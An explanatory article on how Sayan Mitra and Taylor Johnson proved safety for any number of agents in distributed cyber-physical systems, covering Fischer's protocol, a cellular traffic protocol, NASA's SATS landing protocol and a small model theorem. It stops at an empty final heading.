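# Sayan Mitra and Taylor Johnson on verifying distributed cyber-physical systems with any number of agents

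## Background: proving safety for any number of agents

Designers of protocols for aircraft, cars and robots want to guarantee that the vehicles never collide. For a small fixed number of vehicles, software can often check this by working through everything the system might do. In practice the number varies, and a proof that a landing protocol is safe for three aircraft does not by itself show that it is safe for four or forty.

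Sayan Mitra and Taylor T. Johnson worked on this question between 2010 and 2015. Mitra was on the faculty of the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, where he advised Johnson's master's degree, completed in 2010, and doctorate, completed in 2013. Johnson is now at Vanderbilt University. Their field is formal verification, which means proving mathematically, preferably by computer, that a model of a system has some property in all circumstances.

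### Agents and hybrid automata

*Fault-Tolerant Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (Johnson, 2010) defines a distributed cyber-physical system as a collection of computers that communicate with one another and each interact with the physical world. An agent is one computer together with its sensors and actuators (motors, brakes, valves). Examples of such systems include search-and-rescue robots, the vehicles of an automated highway, and the generators and controllers of a future electric grid. A software fault can cause a physical accident, as when a robot's computer fails and the robot hits its neighbour. Recovery is also harder than in an ordinary computer network, because a program can reset its variables but can't reset a car's position in the same way.

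A model of an agent has to cover both software, which moves in steps, and motion, which is continuous. A hybrid automaton combines the two. It is a finite-state machine with real-valued variables, in which each state, or mode, has a rule for how the variables change over time. Further conditions determine when the machine may switch modes and when it must. *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* (Henzinger, 1996) gives the example of a thermostat, whose one variable x is the temperature. In the mode Off, x falls at the rate 0.1x. In the mode On, x changes at the rate 5 − 0.1x, so it rises at ordinary temperatures. The heater may come on once x is below 19 degrees and must come on by the time x reaches 18. The model deliberately leaves open where in that range the heater comes on, so a proof has to cover every possibility.

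Equations like these are hard for automatic tools to handle, and much of the field uses coarser models, such as rectangular dynamics, in which each variable changes at a rate that can be anything between two constants. In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) described a water tank whose level falls at 2 to 4 centimetres per second or rises at 1 to 3, depending on a valve. After t seconds of falling from height h, the level can be anywhere between h − 4t and h − 2t. A variable whose rate is always exactly 1 is a clock, and an automaton whose variables are all clocks is a timed automaton.

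The thermostat also fits this scheme, but only approximately. While the heater is off, the temperature stays between 18 and 22 degrees, so it falls at a rate between 1.8 and 2.2. A rectangular model with those bounds has every behaviour of the original and some extra ones. The thermostat is therefore safe if the rectangular model is safe, but it may also be safe when the rectangular model is not, because the unsafe behaviour may be one of the extra ones.

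### The problem for every N

Now take N copies of one automaton, A₁ to A_N, identical except for their identities, and run them in parallel. The notation for this is A₁ ‖ … ‖ A_N. Time passes equally for all of them, and in between, one agent or a few acting jointly make a discrete step. Let P be a safety property, a statement that something bad never happens, for example that no two aircraft ever come within a distance d of each other. The parameterized verification problem, or uniform verification problem in the language of Johnson (2014), in *Uniform verification of safety for parameterized networks of hybrid automata*, is to prove:

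*for all N: A₁ ‖ … ‖ A_N satisfies P.*

The system satisfies P if P is true in every reachable state. A state is reachable if the system can get to it from a permitted start through some sequence of steps and stretches of time.

Checking one size at a time cannot prove a protocol safe for every number of agents, because there are infinitely many sizes to check. A protocol with a queue for five agents, for example, might be safe with up to five and fail with six. Simulation is weaker still, since finitely many runs cannot exclude a violation even in a single system of fixed size, as Mitra, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2013) pointed out. Their example was Alice, Caltech's driverless van in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a competition for autonomous vehicles. Alice had covered more than 300 miles of test drives without trouble. During the competition, its obstacle avoidance interacted with a limit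 on steering at low speed in a way nobody had foreseen, and the van stuttered in the middle of a busy intersection.

The computation needed also grows quickly with the number of agents. The state space of a parallel composition is the product of the state spaces of its parts, so N agents with four modes each have 4ᴺ joint modes, which is 64 for three agents, about a million for ten and about a trillion for twenty. Each agent also has its own continuous variables. If each has one clock, verifying twenty agents means analyzing regions in twenty-dimensional space, potentially for each of the trillion joint modes.

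What one would like is an algorithm that takes any automaton and any P and answers for all N at once. No such algorithm exists. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that the problem is undecidable even for finite-state agents, which have no continuous variables at all. (The proof took three pages. In *Two three pages papers* (2012), Apt worked out that it had earned more than 90 citations per page.)

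A result of this kind is plausible because agents can imitate a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. If each agent stores one cell of the machine's tape, N agents can imitate the machine for as long as it needs no more than N cells. Let P be the statement that the agents' imitation never halts. P holds for every N exactly when the machine itself never halts, and Turing showed that no algorithm can decide that in general.

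In *Multi-Clock Timed Networks*, Abdulla, Deneux and Mahata (2004) considered a finite-state controller together with any number of identical timed agents. An algorithm can decide safety for all N if each agent has a single real-valued clock, but they proved that no algorithm can if each agent has two. In their construction, the agents form a chain in which each agent's second clock has the same value as the next agent's first clock, and the length of the chain stores a number. Two such chains give the system two counters, which make it as powerful as a Turing machine. The result depends on time being continuous. When clocks advance in discrete ticks, the problem is decidable for any finite number of clocks per agent.

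With rectangular dynamics, verification can be difficult even for a single agent (N = 1). Henzinger and colleagues showed that reachability for one rectangular automaton is decidable if the automaton never compares variables with different rate bounds and resets a variable to a new value whenever that variable's rate bounds change. Without the resets, the problem is undecidable even for an automaton with ordinary clocks and one stopwatch. The reset requirement does not suit vehicles well, because an aircraft's position does not jump to a new value when it slows down.

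Undecidability rules out a method that gives the right answer on every input, but a method can still succeed on many useful protocols and fail to reach an answer on others. Mitra and Johnson went on to build methods of this kind.

### Inductive invariants and Fischer's protocol

An invariant is a statement that is true in every reachable state. It is inductive if it is true in every permitted starting state and if every step and every stretch of time preserves it. The second condition applies to all states in which the statement is true, including states the system can never reach, so it can be checked one step at a time without computing which states are reachable. If an inductive invariant implies P, the system is safe.

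Fischer's mutual exclusion protocol is the stock example. N agents share a resource that only one of them may use at a time. They also share a variable g, which holds either the identity of one agent or the value "free". Agent i has a clock xᵢ and four modes:

- **Idle.** If g is free, the agent may start trying, and it sets xᵢ to 0.
- **Trying.** The agent must write its identity into g before xᵢ exceeds a constant A. It then sets xᵢ to 0 again and starts waiting.
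- **Waiting.** The agent waits until xᵢ is at least a constant B and reads g. If g still holds i, the agent enters the critical mode. Otherwise it goes back to idle.
- **Critical.** The agent uses the resource. On leaving, it sets g to free.

Safety depends on A being less than B. Suppose A is 3 seconds, B is 5, and agents 1 and 2 both find g free at time 0. Agent 1 writes its identity immediately. Agent 2 has to write by time 3, so when agent 1 reads g at time 5, it finds a 2 there and withdraws. If A is instead 5 and B is 3, agent 1 can write at time 0, still find its own identity at time 3 and enter. Agent 2 can then write at time 4, find its own identity at time 7 and enter as well, possibly while agent 1 is still inside.

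With A less than B, then, mutual exclusion is true: no two agents are ever critical together. Yet it is not inductive. Consider a state in which agent 1 is critical, while agent 2 is waiting with g = 2 and x₂ ≥ B. Only one agent is critical, so mutual exclusion holds, but in the next step agent 2 enters and it fails. The protocol never reaches that state. The bare statement of mutual exclusion does not exclude it, however, and an induction has only that statement to work with. The remedy is to prove something stronger. The following three lemmas, for any two different agents i and j, are enough:

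- **While i is critical, g = i.** Only a trying agent can write its identity over g, and no agent is trying while i is critical. Nor can some other critical agent leave and free g, because g would have to hold that agent's identity too.
- **While i is critical, j is not trying.** Agent j cannot start trying, since g is not free. Agent i, for its part, cannot enter while j is still trying: it would need g = i and xᵢ ≥ B, and the clock comparison in the last lemma would then put xⱼ at B or more, whereas a trying agent's clock never exceeds A.
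- **If i is waiting, g = i and j is trying, then xᵢ ≤ xⱼ.** When i writes to g, its clock is at 0. From then on both clocks advance equally, and no further agent can start trying until g is free again.

The three lemmas together are inductive, and they imply mutual exclusion because g cannot hold two identities. The proof uses the condition A < B only once, in the case where agent i tries to go in too early. Each lemma concerns two agents and the shared variable, so the proof never uses N and holds for any number of agents.

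With rectangular dynamics, the clocks can be imperfect, running at any rate between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The comparison xᵢ ≤ xⱼ may then fail, so the proof must use the weaker (1 − ε)xᵢ ≤ (1 + ε)xⱼ instead. The same argument now requires (1 + ε)A < (1 − ε)B. With A = 5 and B = 6, the protocol is safe on perfect clocks but unsafe on clocks that may be wrong by ten percent, because 1.1 × 5 = 5.5 is more than 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. A fast agent can then finish its wait just before a slow one writes.

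### Earlier routes to a proof

Checking lemmas like these is routine, but finding them takes insight, which for a long time had to come from a person. Researchers wrote such proofs by hand, and some then checked them with a theorem prover, a program that verifies each logical step. Luchangco (1995) did this for the timing of Fischer's protocol in *Using Simulation Techniques to Prove Timing Properties*, using invariants and step-by-step comparisons between models, and developed a framework for verifying the proofs with a set of tools called Larch. A theorem prover adds confidence in a proof, but a person still has to supply the ideas for each new protocol.

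Researchers first developed automatic methods for agents without continuous variables. According to *Model checking and abstraction to the aid of parameterized systems (a survey)*, a combination of techniques can often reduce the question about all N to a question about one finite-state system, which a model checker (a program that explores all reachable states) can answer.

Carioni, Ghilardi and Ranise (2010), in *MCMT in the Land of Parameterized Timed Automata*, then applied MCMT, a model checker that represents infinite sets of states by logical formulas, to standard algorithms for timed agents, including Fischer's protocol. In preliminary experiments, MCMT solved the problem for all N more easily than Uppaal, a leading tool for timed automata, and similar systems solved it for a single large N, although the general problem sounds harder. Carioni and colleagues believed the reason was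 symmetry. When the agents are interchangeable, one formula about a pair of agents covers every pair, whereas a tool with a fixed N may have to treat many pairs separately.

Modeling vehicles whose speeds are known only within bounds requires more than clocks. Johnson's dissertation presents the first fully automatic proofs, for any number of agents, about networks with rectangular dynamics, which can describe such vehicles. *A Small Model Theorem for Rectangular Hybrid Automata Networks* (Johnson and Mitra, 2012) proves the central result, which reduces checking every number of agents N to checking finitely many network sizes. Johnson and Mitra applied it to an aircraft landing protocol and to Fischer's protocol. Their tool Passel later also searched for the invariants needed for the proofs. They had proved their first protocol, for road traffic, safe by hand.

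## 2010 to 2015: a traffic protocol proved safe by hand

*Safe and Stabilizing Distributed Cellular Flows* (Johnson, Mitra and Manamcheri, 2010) describes a protocol that moves vehicles across a plane without a central controller. The plane consists of cells, which are the agents. Each cell has a computer that moves the vehicles in that cell and exchanges messages with the computers of adjoining cells. Johnson's master's thesis contains the full model and proofs.

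The protocol must always keep vehicles a minimum distance apart, even if some of the computers crash. Once crashes stop, it must also bring every vehicle to the target if a working path still leads there. This second requirement is a case of self-stabilization, an idea Dijkstra introduced. A self-stabilizing system returns to correct operation without outside help once new failures stop. Johnson defines this with two sets of states, a smaller set of legal states inside a larger set. Failures can take the system out of the legal states but never out of the larger set. Without new failures, the system returns to a legal state and stays within the legal set. For the traffic protocol, the larger set contains the states in which vehicles are far enough apart, and in the legal states the routes are also correct.

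### Cells and vehicles

The 2010 version uses a square grid of cells with sides of length 1. One cell is the target, which removes the vehicles that reach it, and one or more source cells add new ones. Each vehicle is a square with sides of length l. Two vehicles on the same cell must have a gap of at least r between them, horizontally or vertically, which puts their centres at least d = l + r apart in that direction. A moving vehicle covers a distance v, which must be less than l, in each round. For example, with l = 0.25, r = 0.05 and v = 0.1, d is 0.3, and a vehicle that never has to wait crosses a cell in eight rounds.

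All vehicles on a cell move together, in the same direction and at the same speed, or all of them stand still. Vehicles in dense, fast highway traffic can settle on their own into a fixed lattice with no relative motion, though Johnson concedes that the assumption may seem surprising, since drivers in light traffic choose their own speeds. In other systems the cells move the objects on them, as when a grid of conveyors carries packages. Robots that move themselves can also cooperate to imitate a cell. The conveyors fit the model best, because a highway lattice forms only in some conditions, and the protocol needs vehicles to keep in step all the time, including when a cell stops and starts.

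### One round

All cells work in synchronous rounds. At the start of a round, each cell sends its current data to its neighbours, the cells that share a side with it. It then goes through three steps.

The first step, Route, estimates the distance to the target, counted in cells. The target's own distance is 0. Every other working cell takes the smallest distance among its neighbours and adds 1:

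*distance of i = 1 + the minimum of the distances of i's neighbours.*

Route picks the neighbour with the smallest distance as a cell's next cell, and breaks ties by choosing the lower identifier. A crashed cell counts as infinitely far away, so Route never picks it.

In the second step, Signal, each cell decides which neighbour may send vehicles in. The candidates are the neighbours that have vehicles and whose next cell is this one. A token marks one of them, and the cell checks the strip of width d along the side it shares with that neighbour. If the strip is clear of vehicles, the cell gives the neighbour permission, and the token passes to another candidate if there is one. Otherwise, the cell gives no neighbour permission in this round, and the token stays where it is.

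The last step is Move. A cell that has permission from its next cell moves all its vehicles toward that cell by v. Any vehicle that crosses the shared side now belongs to the next cell, and the model places it just inside, touching that side. A cell without permission keeps its vehicles still.

Suppose six cells form two rows, with T, A and B above D, E and F. T is the target. Then A crashes. The table gives each cell's distance and next cell, with ties going to the earlier letter.

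| | A | B | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | 1, to T | 2, to A | 1, to T | 2, to A | 3, to B |
| One round after | crashed | 4, to F | 1, to T | 2, to D | 3, to B |
| Two rounds after | crashed | 4, to F | 1, to T | 2, to D | 3, to E |

In the first round after the crash, F is B's only working neighbour, so B aims for F. But F still has B's old distance of 2, so it keeps aiming for B. For one round the two cells aim for each other. Then F receives B's new distance of 4 and switches to E, and traffic from B goes through F, E and D. The vehicles on A stay there permanently.

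### Why the vehicles stay apart

The safety property is that any two vehicles on the same cell have centres at least d apart horizontally or vertically. Johnson proves by induction that every step preserves it. A crash moves no vehicles, so he only has to check complete rounds. If no vehicle enters a cell during a round, the vehicles that remain on it have all made the same movement, so the distances between them are unchanged.

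If a vehicle enters from the left, for example, Move places it against the cell's left side, where it takes up the first l of the width. Signal permits entry only if the first l + r is clear, so the gap to the vehicles already there is at least r, provided that they have not moved left in the same round.

They could have done so only if the two cells had given each other permission, which is possible while both point at each other, as B and F do in the example. In that case both strips along the common side were clear. Vehicles on either side were at least l + r from the boundary and moved by v, which is less than l, so none crossed. Vehicles may move into the strip later in the round, so the condition that it is clear is not an invariant, but the proof uses that condition only at the moment when Signal gives permission.

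Johnson's written proof compares a vehicle entering a cell only with the vehicles already there, so it leaves out the case where two vehicles travelling side by side enter in the same round. Safety still holds in this case. Because both vehicles crossed the side in a single round, they were less than v apart in the direction of travel. Since v is less than d, they must have been at least d apart in the other direction, and crossing does not change this. A theorem prover would not have accepted the proof without this step.

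The theorem guarantees the minimum separation only between vehicles on the same cell, although Johnson and colleagues describe it as holding between vehicles at all times. Two vehicles on opposite sides of a cell boundary can be closer than r. Their centres stay at least l apart, so they may touch but do not overlap.

### Recovery and progress

Johnson proves that if a cell is h steps from the target through working cells, its distance estimate and its choice of next cell are correct within h rounds of the last crash and stay correct. Correct distances spread outwards from the target by one cell per round. Outdated estimates can survive for a while, but each round adds 1 to them, so after h rounds any estimate that still rests on old data is greater than h, the cell's true distance. A shortest path never visits a cell twice, so the routes settle in at most as many rounds as there are cells,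 which is 64 on an 8 × 8 grid.

Correct routes do not guarantee that vehicles arrive, because a cell might never get permission to move. The progress theorem, which is proved in two parts, assumes that crashes eventually stop, that the target never crashes, and that the sources do not block their neighbours forever by adding vehicles.

One part of the proof uses a ranking function, a quantity that falls whenever the system makes progress and cannot fall forever. For each vehicle, it combines the distance of the vehicle's cell from the target with the vehicle's own distance from the side it has to cross. The first distance takes priority in comparisons. Whenever the cell has permission, the vehicle either gets closer to the side by a fixed amount v or crosses into a cell closer to the target, so it reaches the side after finitely many moves.

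The other part shows, by induction on the distance from the target, that cells keep getting permission. The target is always empty, so it can give a neighbour permission in every round, and each of its at most four neighbours gets a turn within four rounds. If a cell keeps getting permission, its vehicles keep leaving, so a blocked strip eventually clears. Meanwhile the token stays with the neighbour whose turn it is, and no other neighbour can send in vehicles to refill the strip. The neighbour with the token therefore gets permission too. The theorem sets no limit on how long a vehicle's journey takes.

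None of these arguments depends on the number of cells or vehicles. The separation proof involves an arbitrary cell, one neighbour and two vehicles. The progress proof follows a single vehicle, and its induction works for any distance from the target. Only the time the routes take to settle grows with the grid. In *Safe and Stabilizing Distributed Multi-Path Cellular Flows*, Johnson and Mitra (2012) suggested the problem as a test case for automatic parameterized verification because the proofs don't depend on the number of cells or vehicles and cells communicate only with their neighbours.

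### Other tilings and crossing traffic

The 2012 paper, a preprint of the journal article of the same title (Johnson and Mitra, 2015), generalizes the protocol. Vehicles are now discs, and cells can be convex polygons other than squares, with some restrictions. For each side of a cell, there must be one direction in which every point of the cell can move to reach that side without leaving the cell, which rules out hexagons. The entry zones on the two sides of a boundary must also be equally long. In a tiling that mixes squares and triangles, the zone in the triangle is shorter than the one in the square, so vehicles leaving the square side by side would have to squeeze together.

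The larger change is that traffic comes in several colours, each with its own source and target. A cell holds only one colour at a time, so traffic can deadlock. For example, red vehicles may have to cross a bridge one cell wide and five cells long in one direction, and blue vehicles in the other. If blue vehicles enter at one end while red ones are coming from the other, neither colour can ever move again. The separation theorem does not rule this out, because all the vehicles are still safely apart.

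Johnson and Mitra added a step called Lock between Route and Signal. Cells pass on lists of the cells on each colour's path until every cell has the complete paths and can compute where they overlap. A mutual exclusion algorithm then picks one colour from each group of colours with overlapping paths, and only vehicles of that colour may enter the shared cells. When a distributed snapshot algorithm finds that the shared cells are empty again, another colour gets its turn. Johnson and Mitra took both algorithms from the literature and relied on their correctness.

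Lock makes the protocol less local because the cells of an intersection have to coordinate even if they are far apart. The program waits 2Δ rounds before assigning locks, where Δ is a bound on the length of the communication paths. In the worst case, Δ equals the number of cells. The proof still covers any number of cells, but each cell's program has to contain a bound on that number.

Separation holds whichever cells crash, but crashes can still cause deadlock. When a cell fails, traffic takes new routes, which may overlap on cells that already hold vehicles of different colours. Johnson and Mitra therefore proved progress only for failures after which the shared cells hold at most one colour. They noted that a central coordinator could avoid such deadlocks by telling all cells to stop giving permission when it detects a crash, but that would bring back the central controller. They also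 suggested a more complex routing algorithm that would temporarily move some vehicles out of the way, and left it to future work.

### Simulations

The proofs do not give the rate at which vehicles arrive, so Johnson measured it in simulations on an 8 × 8 grid. In one set, vehicles with l = 0.25 travelled along a straight path of eight cells for 2,500 rounds, at speeds from 0.05 to 0.25. The number of arrivals per round fell as the required gap grew and levelled off at a gap of about 0.55, when each cell held roughly one vehicle. Higher speeds mostly raised the rate, but with very small gaps a speed of 0.1 could give a higher rate than a slightly faster one. Johnson conjectured that faster vehicles cause more blocking. Turns in the path also reduced the rate, again until there was only one vehicle per cell. The plotted rates are all below 0.09, or at best about one arrival every eleven rounds.

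The effect of path length on throughput is unclear. The introduction to the 2012 preprint reports that throughput falls as paths get longer, but its results section and the thesis both report that length makes no difference in the long run.

Johnson also let cells crash and recover at random for 20,000 rounds. In each round, a working cell crashed with a probability between 0.01 and 0.05, and a crashed one recovered with a probability between 0.05 and 0.2. At these rates, between 5 and 50 percent of the cells are down on average. Throughput fell as crashes became more frequent and rose with faster recovery, though with diminishing returns. The theorems do not cover these runs, because the crashes never stop and the crashed cells recover. The runs also used v = l = 0.2, although the model requires v to be less than l, but this matters less because the separation argument works for any v below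 d.

Johnson and Mitra reported total throughput for several colours. With two colours, it fell roughly exponentially as the colours' paths overlapped more. On a path of three shared cells, adding a second colour cut the total by a factor of about 4.5, but adding further colours did not reduce it further, since only one colour can use the intersection at a time.

### What the proofs assume

The proofs treat a round as one indivisible step in which every message arrives and every vehicle moves exactly as planned. Johnson chose synchronous rounds because they simplify the analysis, and separation depends on them. If a permission arrived a round late, the cell that gave it might have since admitted vehicles from another side, and these could be in the strip that had been clear. The model also excludes a crash between Signal and Move. A cell can treat a neighbour's silence as a crash, but the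 model does not include late messages or false distances.

The crashes are mild, because a crashed cell sends no messages and its vehicles stop at once. That is plausible for a conveyor that loses its controller, but much less plausible for fast-moving cars.

In *Safe Flocking in Spite of Actuator Faults* (2010), work that also appears in Johnson's thesis, Johnson and Mitra studied a failure in which vehicles do not stop. Vehicles on parallel lanes have to form an evenly spaced line and travel to a destination. If a vehicle's actuator sticks, the vehicle keeps a constant speed regardless of its computer's commands, and the others have to change lanes to avoid it. They rely on a failure detector, a routine that flags a vehicle if it moves away from its announced target position or moves when it should stay put. No detector of this kind can find every fault, because a vehicle stuck at speed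 zero at the destination behaves exactly like a healthy one, though that fault is harmless. Other faults may take O(N) rounds to detect, where N is the number of vehicles. For example, if the leader is stuck at speed zero, nothing looks wrong until the line has formed, because a healthy leader would also wait until then. For a single stuck vehicle, Johnson proved that the gap never falls below a reduced value r′ if no vehicle moves more than (r − r′)/2k per round, where k is the number of rounds that detection takes. Since k can grow in proportion to N, the speed at which this proof guarantees safety may have to fall as the group gets larger.

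## 2012: a landing protocol for any number of aircraft

Johnson and Mitra took their next protocol from NASA's Small Aircraft Transportation System (SATS), a concept for landing at small airports that have neither a control tower nor radar. In poor weather, such airports handle one aircraft at a time. SATS would let several approach together. Each aircraft would broadcast its position, and the pilots themselves would keep the aircraft apart.

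### How SATS works, and what NASA proved

Carreño and Muñoz's *Safety Verification of the Small Aircraft Transportation System Concept of Operations* describes an airspace that typically extends 12 nautical miles from the airport and 3,000 feet up. The approach path is shaped like a T. An aircraft starts at either end of the crossbar, flies to the middle, turns, and follows the stem to the runway. Each end of the crossbar has two holding altitudes, 2,000 and 3,000 feet, where aircraft circle until their turn comes.

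A computer on the ground, the Airport Management Module, decides which aircraft may enter. It assigns each newcomer an aircraft to follow and an end of the T to return to after a missed approach. It alternates the ends so that two aircraft that miss their approaches one after the other go to different ends. An aircraft may begin its approach if it is first in the landing order or if the aircraft it follows is far enough ahead.

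NASA's first model ignored distances. Muñoz and Dowek (2005), in *Hybrid Verification of an Air Traffic Operational Concept*, compare it to a board game in which the zones of the airspace are the squares, the aircraft are the pieces, and the flight rules determine the moves. With departures included, the model has 24 kinds of move and 54,280 reachable states. An exhaustive search, using an algorithm that NASA's team had proved correct in the theorem prover PVS, showed among other things that an aircraft that misses its approach always finds a free holding place, and that every aircraft eventually lands or leaves.

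The search also ruled out deadlocks. One would occur if an aircraft holding at 2,000 feet had to follow one holding directly above it at 3,000. The lower aircraft couldn't start before the upper one did, and the upper one couldn't descend because the lower one would be in the way. The order in which the ground computer assigns leaders makes this state unreachable.

The model sets no limit in advance on the number of aircraft in a zone, so it could have had infinitely many states, but it turned out to be finite because the rules never allow more than four simultaneous approaches. *SCTL* (2016) later confirmed this limit with a different tool, in a check of eight properties that took less than 30 seconds. NASA's search therefore already covered an unlimited sequence of arrivals, at most four at a time. A proof for any N adds less to the safety of NASA's own rules than one might expect, but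 it doesn't need the limit of four, so the same method can work for protocols without one.

To prove that aircraft keep their distance, Muñoz and Dowek added positions and a range of speeds. Let L be the length of the approach, S₀ the lead that the aircraft in front must have before the next one starts, and v_min and v_max the lowest and highest speeds. The guaranteed spacing on a symmetric approach is

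*S = S₀ − (L − S₀)(v_max − v_min)/v_min.*

In the worst case, the leader flies its remaining distance L − S₀ at the lowest speed while the follower flies at the highest. With an approach L of 15 nautical miles, an initial lead S₀ of 6 and speeds between 90 and 120 knots, the follower can gain 3 miles, which leaves the two aircraft 3 miles apart.

HyTech, a model checker for hybrid automata, could not handle the full model. Muñoz and Dowek instead searched the model's discrete part, which has 2,768 states when departures are left out, and recorded the constraints on positions that each state implies. This produced 117 lemmas about spacing, and PVS proved all of them within a couple of minutes. Umeno (2007) used a more manual method in *Proving safety properties of an aircraft landing protocol*, a master's thesis supervised by Nancy Lynch at MIT. Umeno proved limits on the number of aircraft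 in each zone with invariants, checked that proof in PVS, and then showed that the limits also hold in a model with continuous motion.

### The landing queue as N automata

Johnson and Mitra published two treatments of SATS in 2012. *A Small Model Theorem for Rectangular Hybrid Automata Networks* uses the simpler model, which a reader can follow by hand. Each aircraft has four modes: Fly, Holding, Base (on the approach) and Runway. The model has a single approach path, with no left and right sides.

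Pointer variables record the landing order. The shared variable *last* identifies the aircraft that joined the queue most recently, and each aircraft's variable *next* identifies the aircraft directly ahead of it. A newcomer copies *last* into its *next* and then writes its own identity into *last*. These variables replace the ground computer's instruction about whom to follow.

On the approach, an aircraft's position x grows from 0 to L_B. An aircraft may start when there is nobody ahead of it or when the one ahead has covered at least L_S. The property to prove is that if i is next ahead of j and both are on the approach, then

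*x[i] − x[j] ≥ L_S.*

Suppose L_S = 3, L_B = 10, and every aircraft flies at speed 1. The follower starts at 0 when the leader is at 3 or beyond, and the gap between them then stays constant. Four aircraft can be on the approach at once, for example at 9, 6, 3 and 0, while any number of others can wait in Holding.

### Searching backwards from a collision

In *Parametrized Verification of Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems*, Johnson and Mitra (2012) modelled each aircraft as a timed automaton with counters, some of which may grow without limit. They then used MCMT to search backwards from the set of unsafe states, repeatedly adding every state from which one step, or one stretch of time, leads into the set. The search stops if the set comes to include a permitted starting state, which means the system is unsafe. It also stops if a round adds nothing new. The set has then reached a fixed point,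 and the system is safe because no run from a starting state can enter the set.

In the simple queue, for example, suppose that when an aircraft leaves the approach, every pointer to it becomes empty. A state is unsafe if some aircraft j points to some aircraft i, both are on the approach, and i is less than 3 ahead of j.

- Running time backwards adds nothing, since equal speeds leave the gap as it was.
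- Undoing j's entry adds nothing either. Aircraft j enters at position 0 and only if i is on the approach at 3 or more, so the gap would have been large enough.
- Undoing i's entry adds states in which i is still in Holding although j, which points to it, is already on the approach.
- Two more steps back add the states in which i is in Fly or on the Runway while j is on the approach and points to it.

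The search ends there because aircraft i can't have reached the runway with j still pointing to it, and j can't have entered while i was outside the approach. Every aircraft starts in Fly, so the set contains no starting state and the queue is safe.

The states outside the final set give an inductive invariant: whenever j is on the approach and points to i, i is also on the approach, at least 3 ahead. The original property did not include the first half of that statement. A person writing the proof by hand would have had to think of it, but the backward search produced it mechanically. No formula involved more than two aircraft, so the result holds for every N.

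MCMT does the same with formulas that begin "there are agents z₁, …, zₙ such that …". As Carioni and colleagues explain, one step back from such a formula always gives another of the same kind. To undo a stretch of time, MCMT eliminates the unknown duration from the inequalities. To test for a fixed point, it has to decide whether some agents exist for which a condition holds for *all* agents. It substitutes the named agents for "all agents" in every combination and passes the result to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas over numbers and similar data can be satisfied. With four named agents and three agents to replace, there are 4³ = 64 combinations, so MCMT needs heuristics to skip useless ones.

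Some rules concern all agents at once. For example, time may pass only as long as no aircraft misses a deadline. MCMT replaces such rules with a coarser model, in which agents may stop permanently. As with the rectangular model of the thermostat, a proof that the coarser model is safe also holds for the original system, but a danger found in the coarser model may be a false alarm.

The search is not guaranteed to end, because the agents' clocks and unbounded counters put SATS outside the classes of systems for which researchers have proved termination. The search did end for SATS, and Johnson and Mitra proved several safety properties for every N, most importantly that no two aircraft can collide.

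### Aircraft at different speeds

The timed model can't directly describe an aircraft whose speed can be anywhere from 90 to 120 knots. NASA's hybrid model and rectangular dynamics both allow such a range, but the range makes the separation rule harder to satisfy.

In the example with L_S = 3 and L_B = 10, suppose speeds vary between 1 and 2. The follower starts when the leader is at x = 3. If the leader flies at 1 and the follower at 2, they meet after three time units at x = 6, so waiting for a lead of L_S is not enough. This is consistent with Muñoz and Dowek's formula, which gives 3 − 7 × 1 = −4 and so does not guarantee any separation.

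To preserve a gap of 3 until the leader reaches the end, the follower has to wait for a lead of 6.5. The leader then needs at most 3.5 time units for the rest of the approach, in which the follower covers at most 7. For speeds between a and b, the inductive statement also needs an extra term:

*x[i] − x[j] ≥ L_S + (L_B − x[i])(b − a)/a.*

The extra term is the most that the gap can still shrink before the leader reaches L_B. It is 3.5 when the leader is at 6.5 and falls to 0 at the end of the approach. Without it, the statement would be true but not inductive, even with the longer wait, because it would allow states in which a fast follower is exactly 3 behind a slow leader with half the approach still to go.

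### The small model theorem

For a fixed N, an SMT solver can check directly whether a statement is inductive. The small model theorem of Johnson and Mitra is meant to extend the answer from finitely many sizes to all of them. It applies to assertions of the form "for all agents i₁, …, i_k there are agents j₁, …, j_m such that …", where the rest may refer to the agents' variables and pointers. If such an assertion is true in every system of up to

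*N₀ = (e + 1)(k + 2)*

agents, then according to the theorem it is true in every larger system. Here k is the number of agents in the "for all" part and e is the number of pointer variables.

An inductiveness check can be reworded to fit this form. The check must show that if all pairs of aircraft were properly separated before a step, every pair is separated after it. Equivalently, for every pair, either that pair is separated after the step or some pair was too close before it. N₀ is 2 × 4 = 8 with k = 2 and one pointer, and 15 with three agents and two pointers.

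The proof works by shrinking a counterexample. If the assertion fails in a system with more than N₀ agents, the failure involves k particular agents. The agents to keep are these k, two more for the fixed identities that a formula can mention, and every agent that one of those k + 2 points to. That makes at most (k + 2) + e(k + 2) agents, which is N₀, so at least one agent is left over and can be deleted. The agents involved in the failure keep their positions, modes and pointers, so the smaller system should fail as well. Repeating the deletion brings the system down to N₀ agents.

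This argument has a gap, because the failure also depends on a condition about *all* agents, here that no pair was too close before the step. An agent outside the selected group may have pointed to the deleted agent. It then needs a new target, and there may be none that keeps the condition true.

In a small example of the problem, every agent has a pointer and a label, which is one of the seven days of the week. The assertion is that some agent points to nobody, or to an agent whose label is not the following day. This is always true with six or fewer agents, because if it were false, each agent would point to one labelled with the next day, and all seven labels would have to occur. The assertion has k = 0 and e = 1, so N₀ is 4, and it passes every check up to that size, but it is false for seven agents in a ring, one for each day in order. Longer cycles of labels give counterexamples to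 any other bound that depends only on e and k.

The theorem therefore needs a restriction. It is enough to allow pointers only for the agents in the "for all" part, since the deletion never disturbs those. Alternatively, one can show that the loose pointers can be repaired for the assertion in question.

SATS permits such a repair because its pointers form a queue. When an aircraft is deleted, the one behind it can point to the one that was ahead of it. If all three were on the approach, the new gap is the sum of the two old gaps, so it is at least 2L_S. If the deleted aircraft had nobody ahead, its follower now has nobody ahead, and the separation property holds trivially for it. The aircraft that *last* refers to should also be kept, which raises the bound slightly. The flaw in the general theorem therefore does not undermine the separation result, but a different assertion about this queue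 would need its own argument.

In his dissertation, Johnson uses finite checks only where a small model theorem applies. In other cases, he encodes the conditions for general N and gives them to a theorem prover, so he doesn't need the bound.

### Checking 100 aircraft

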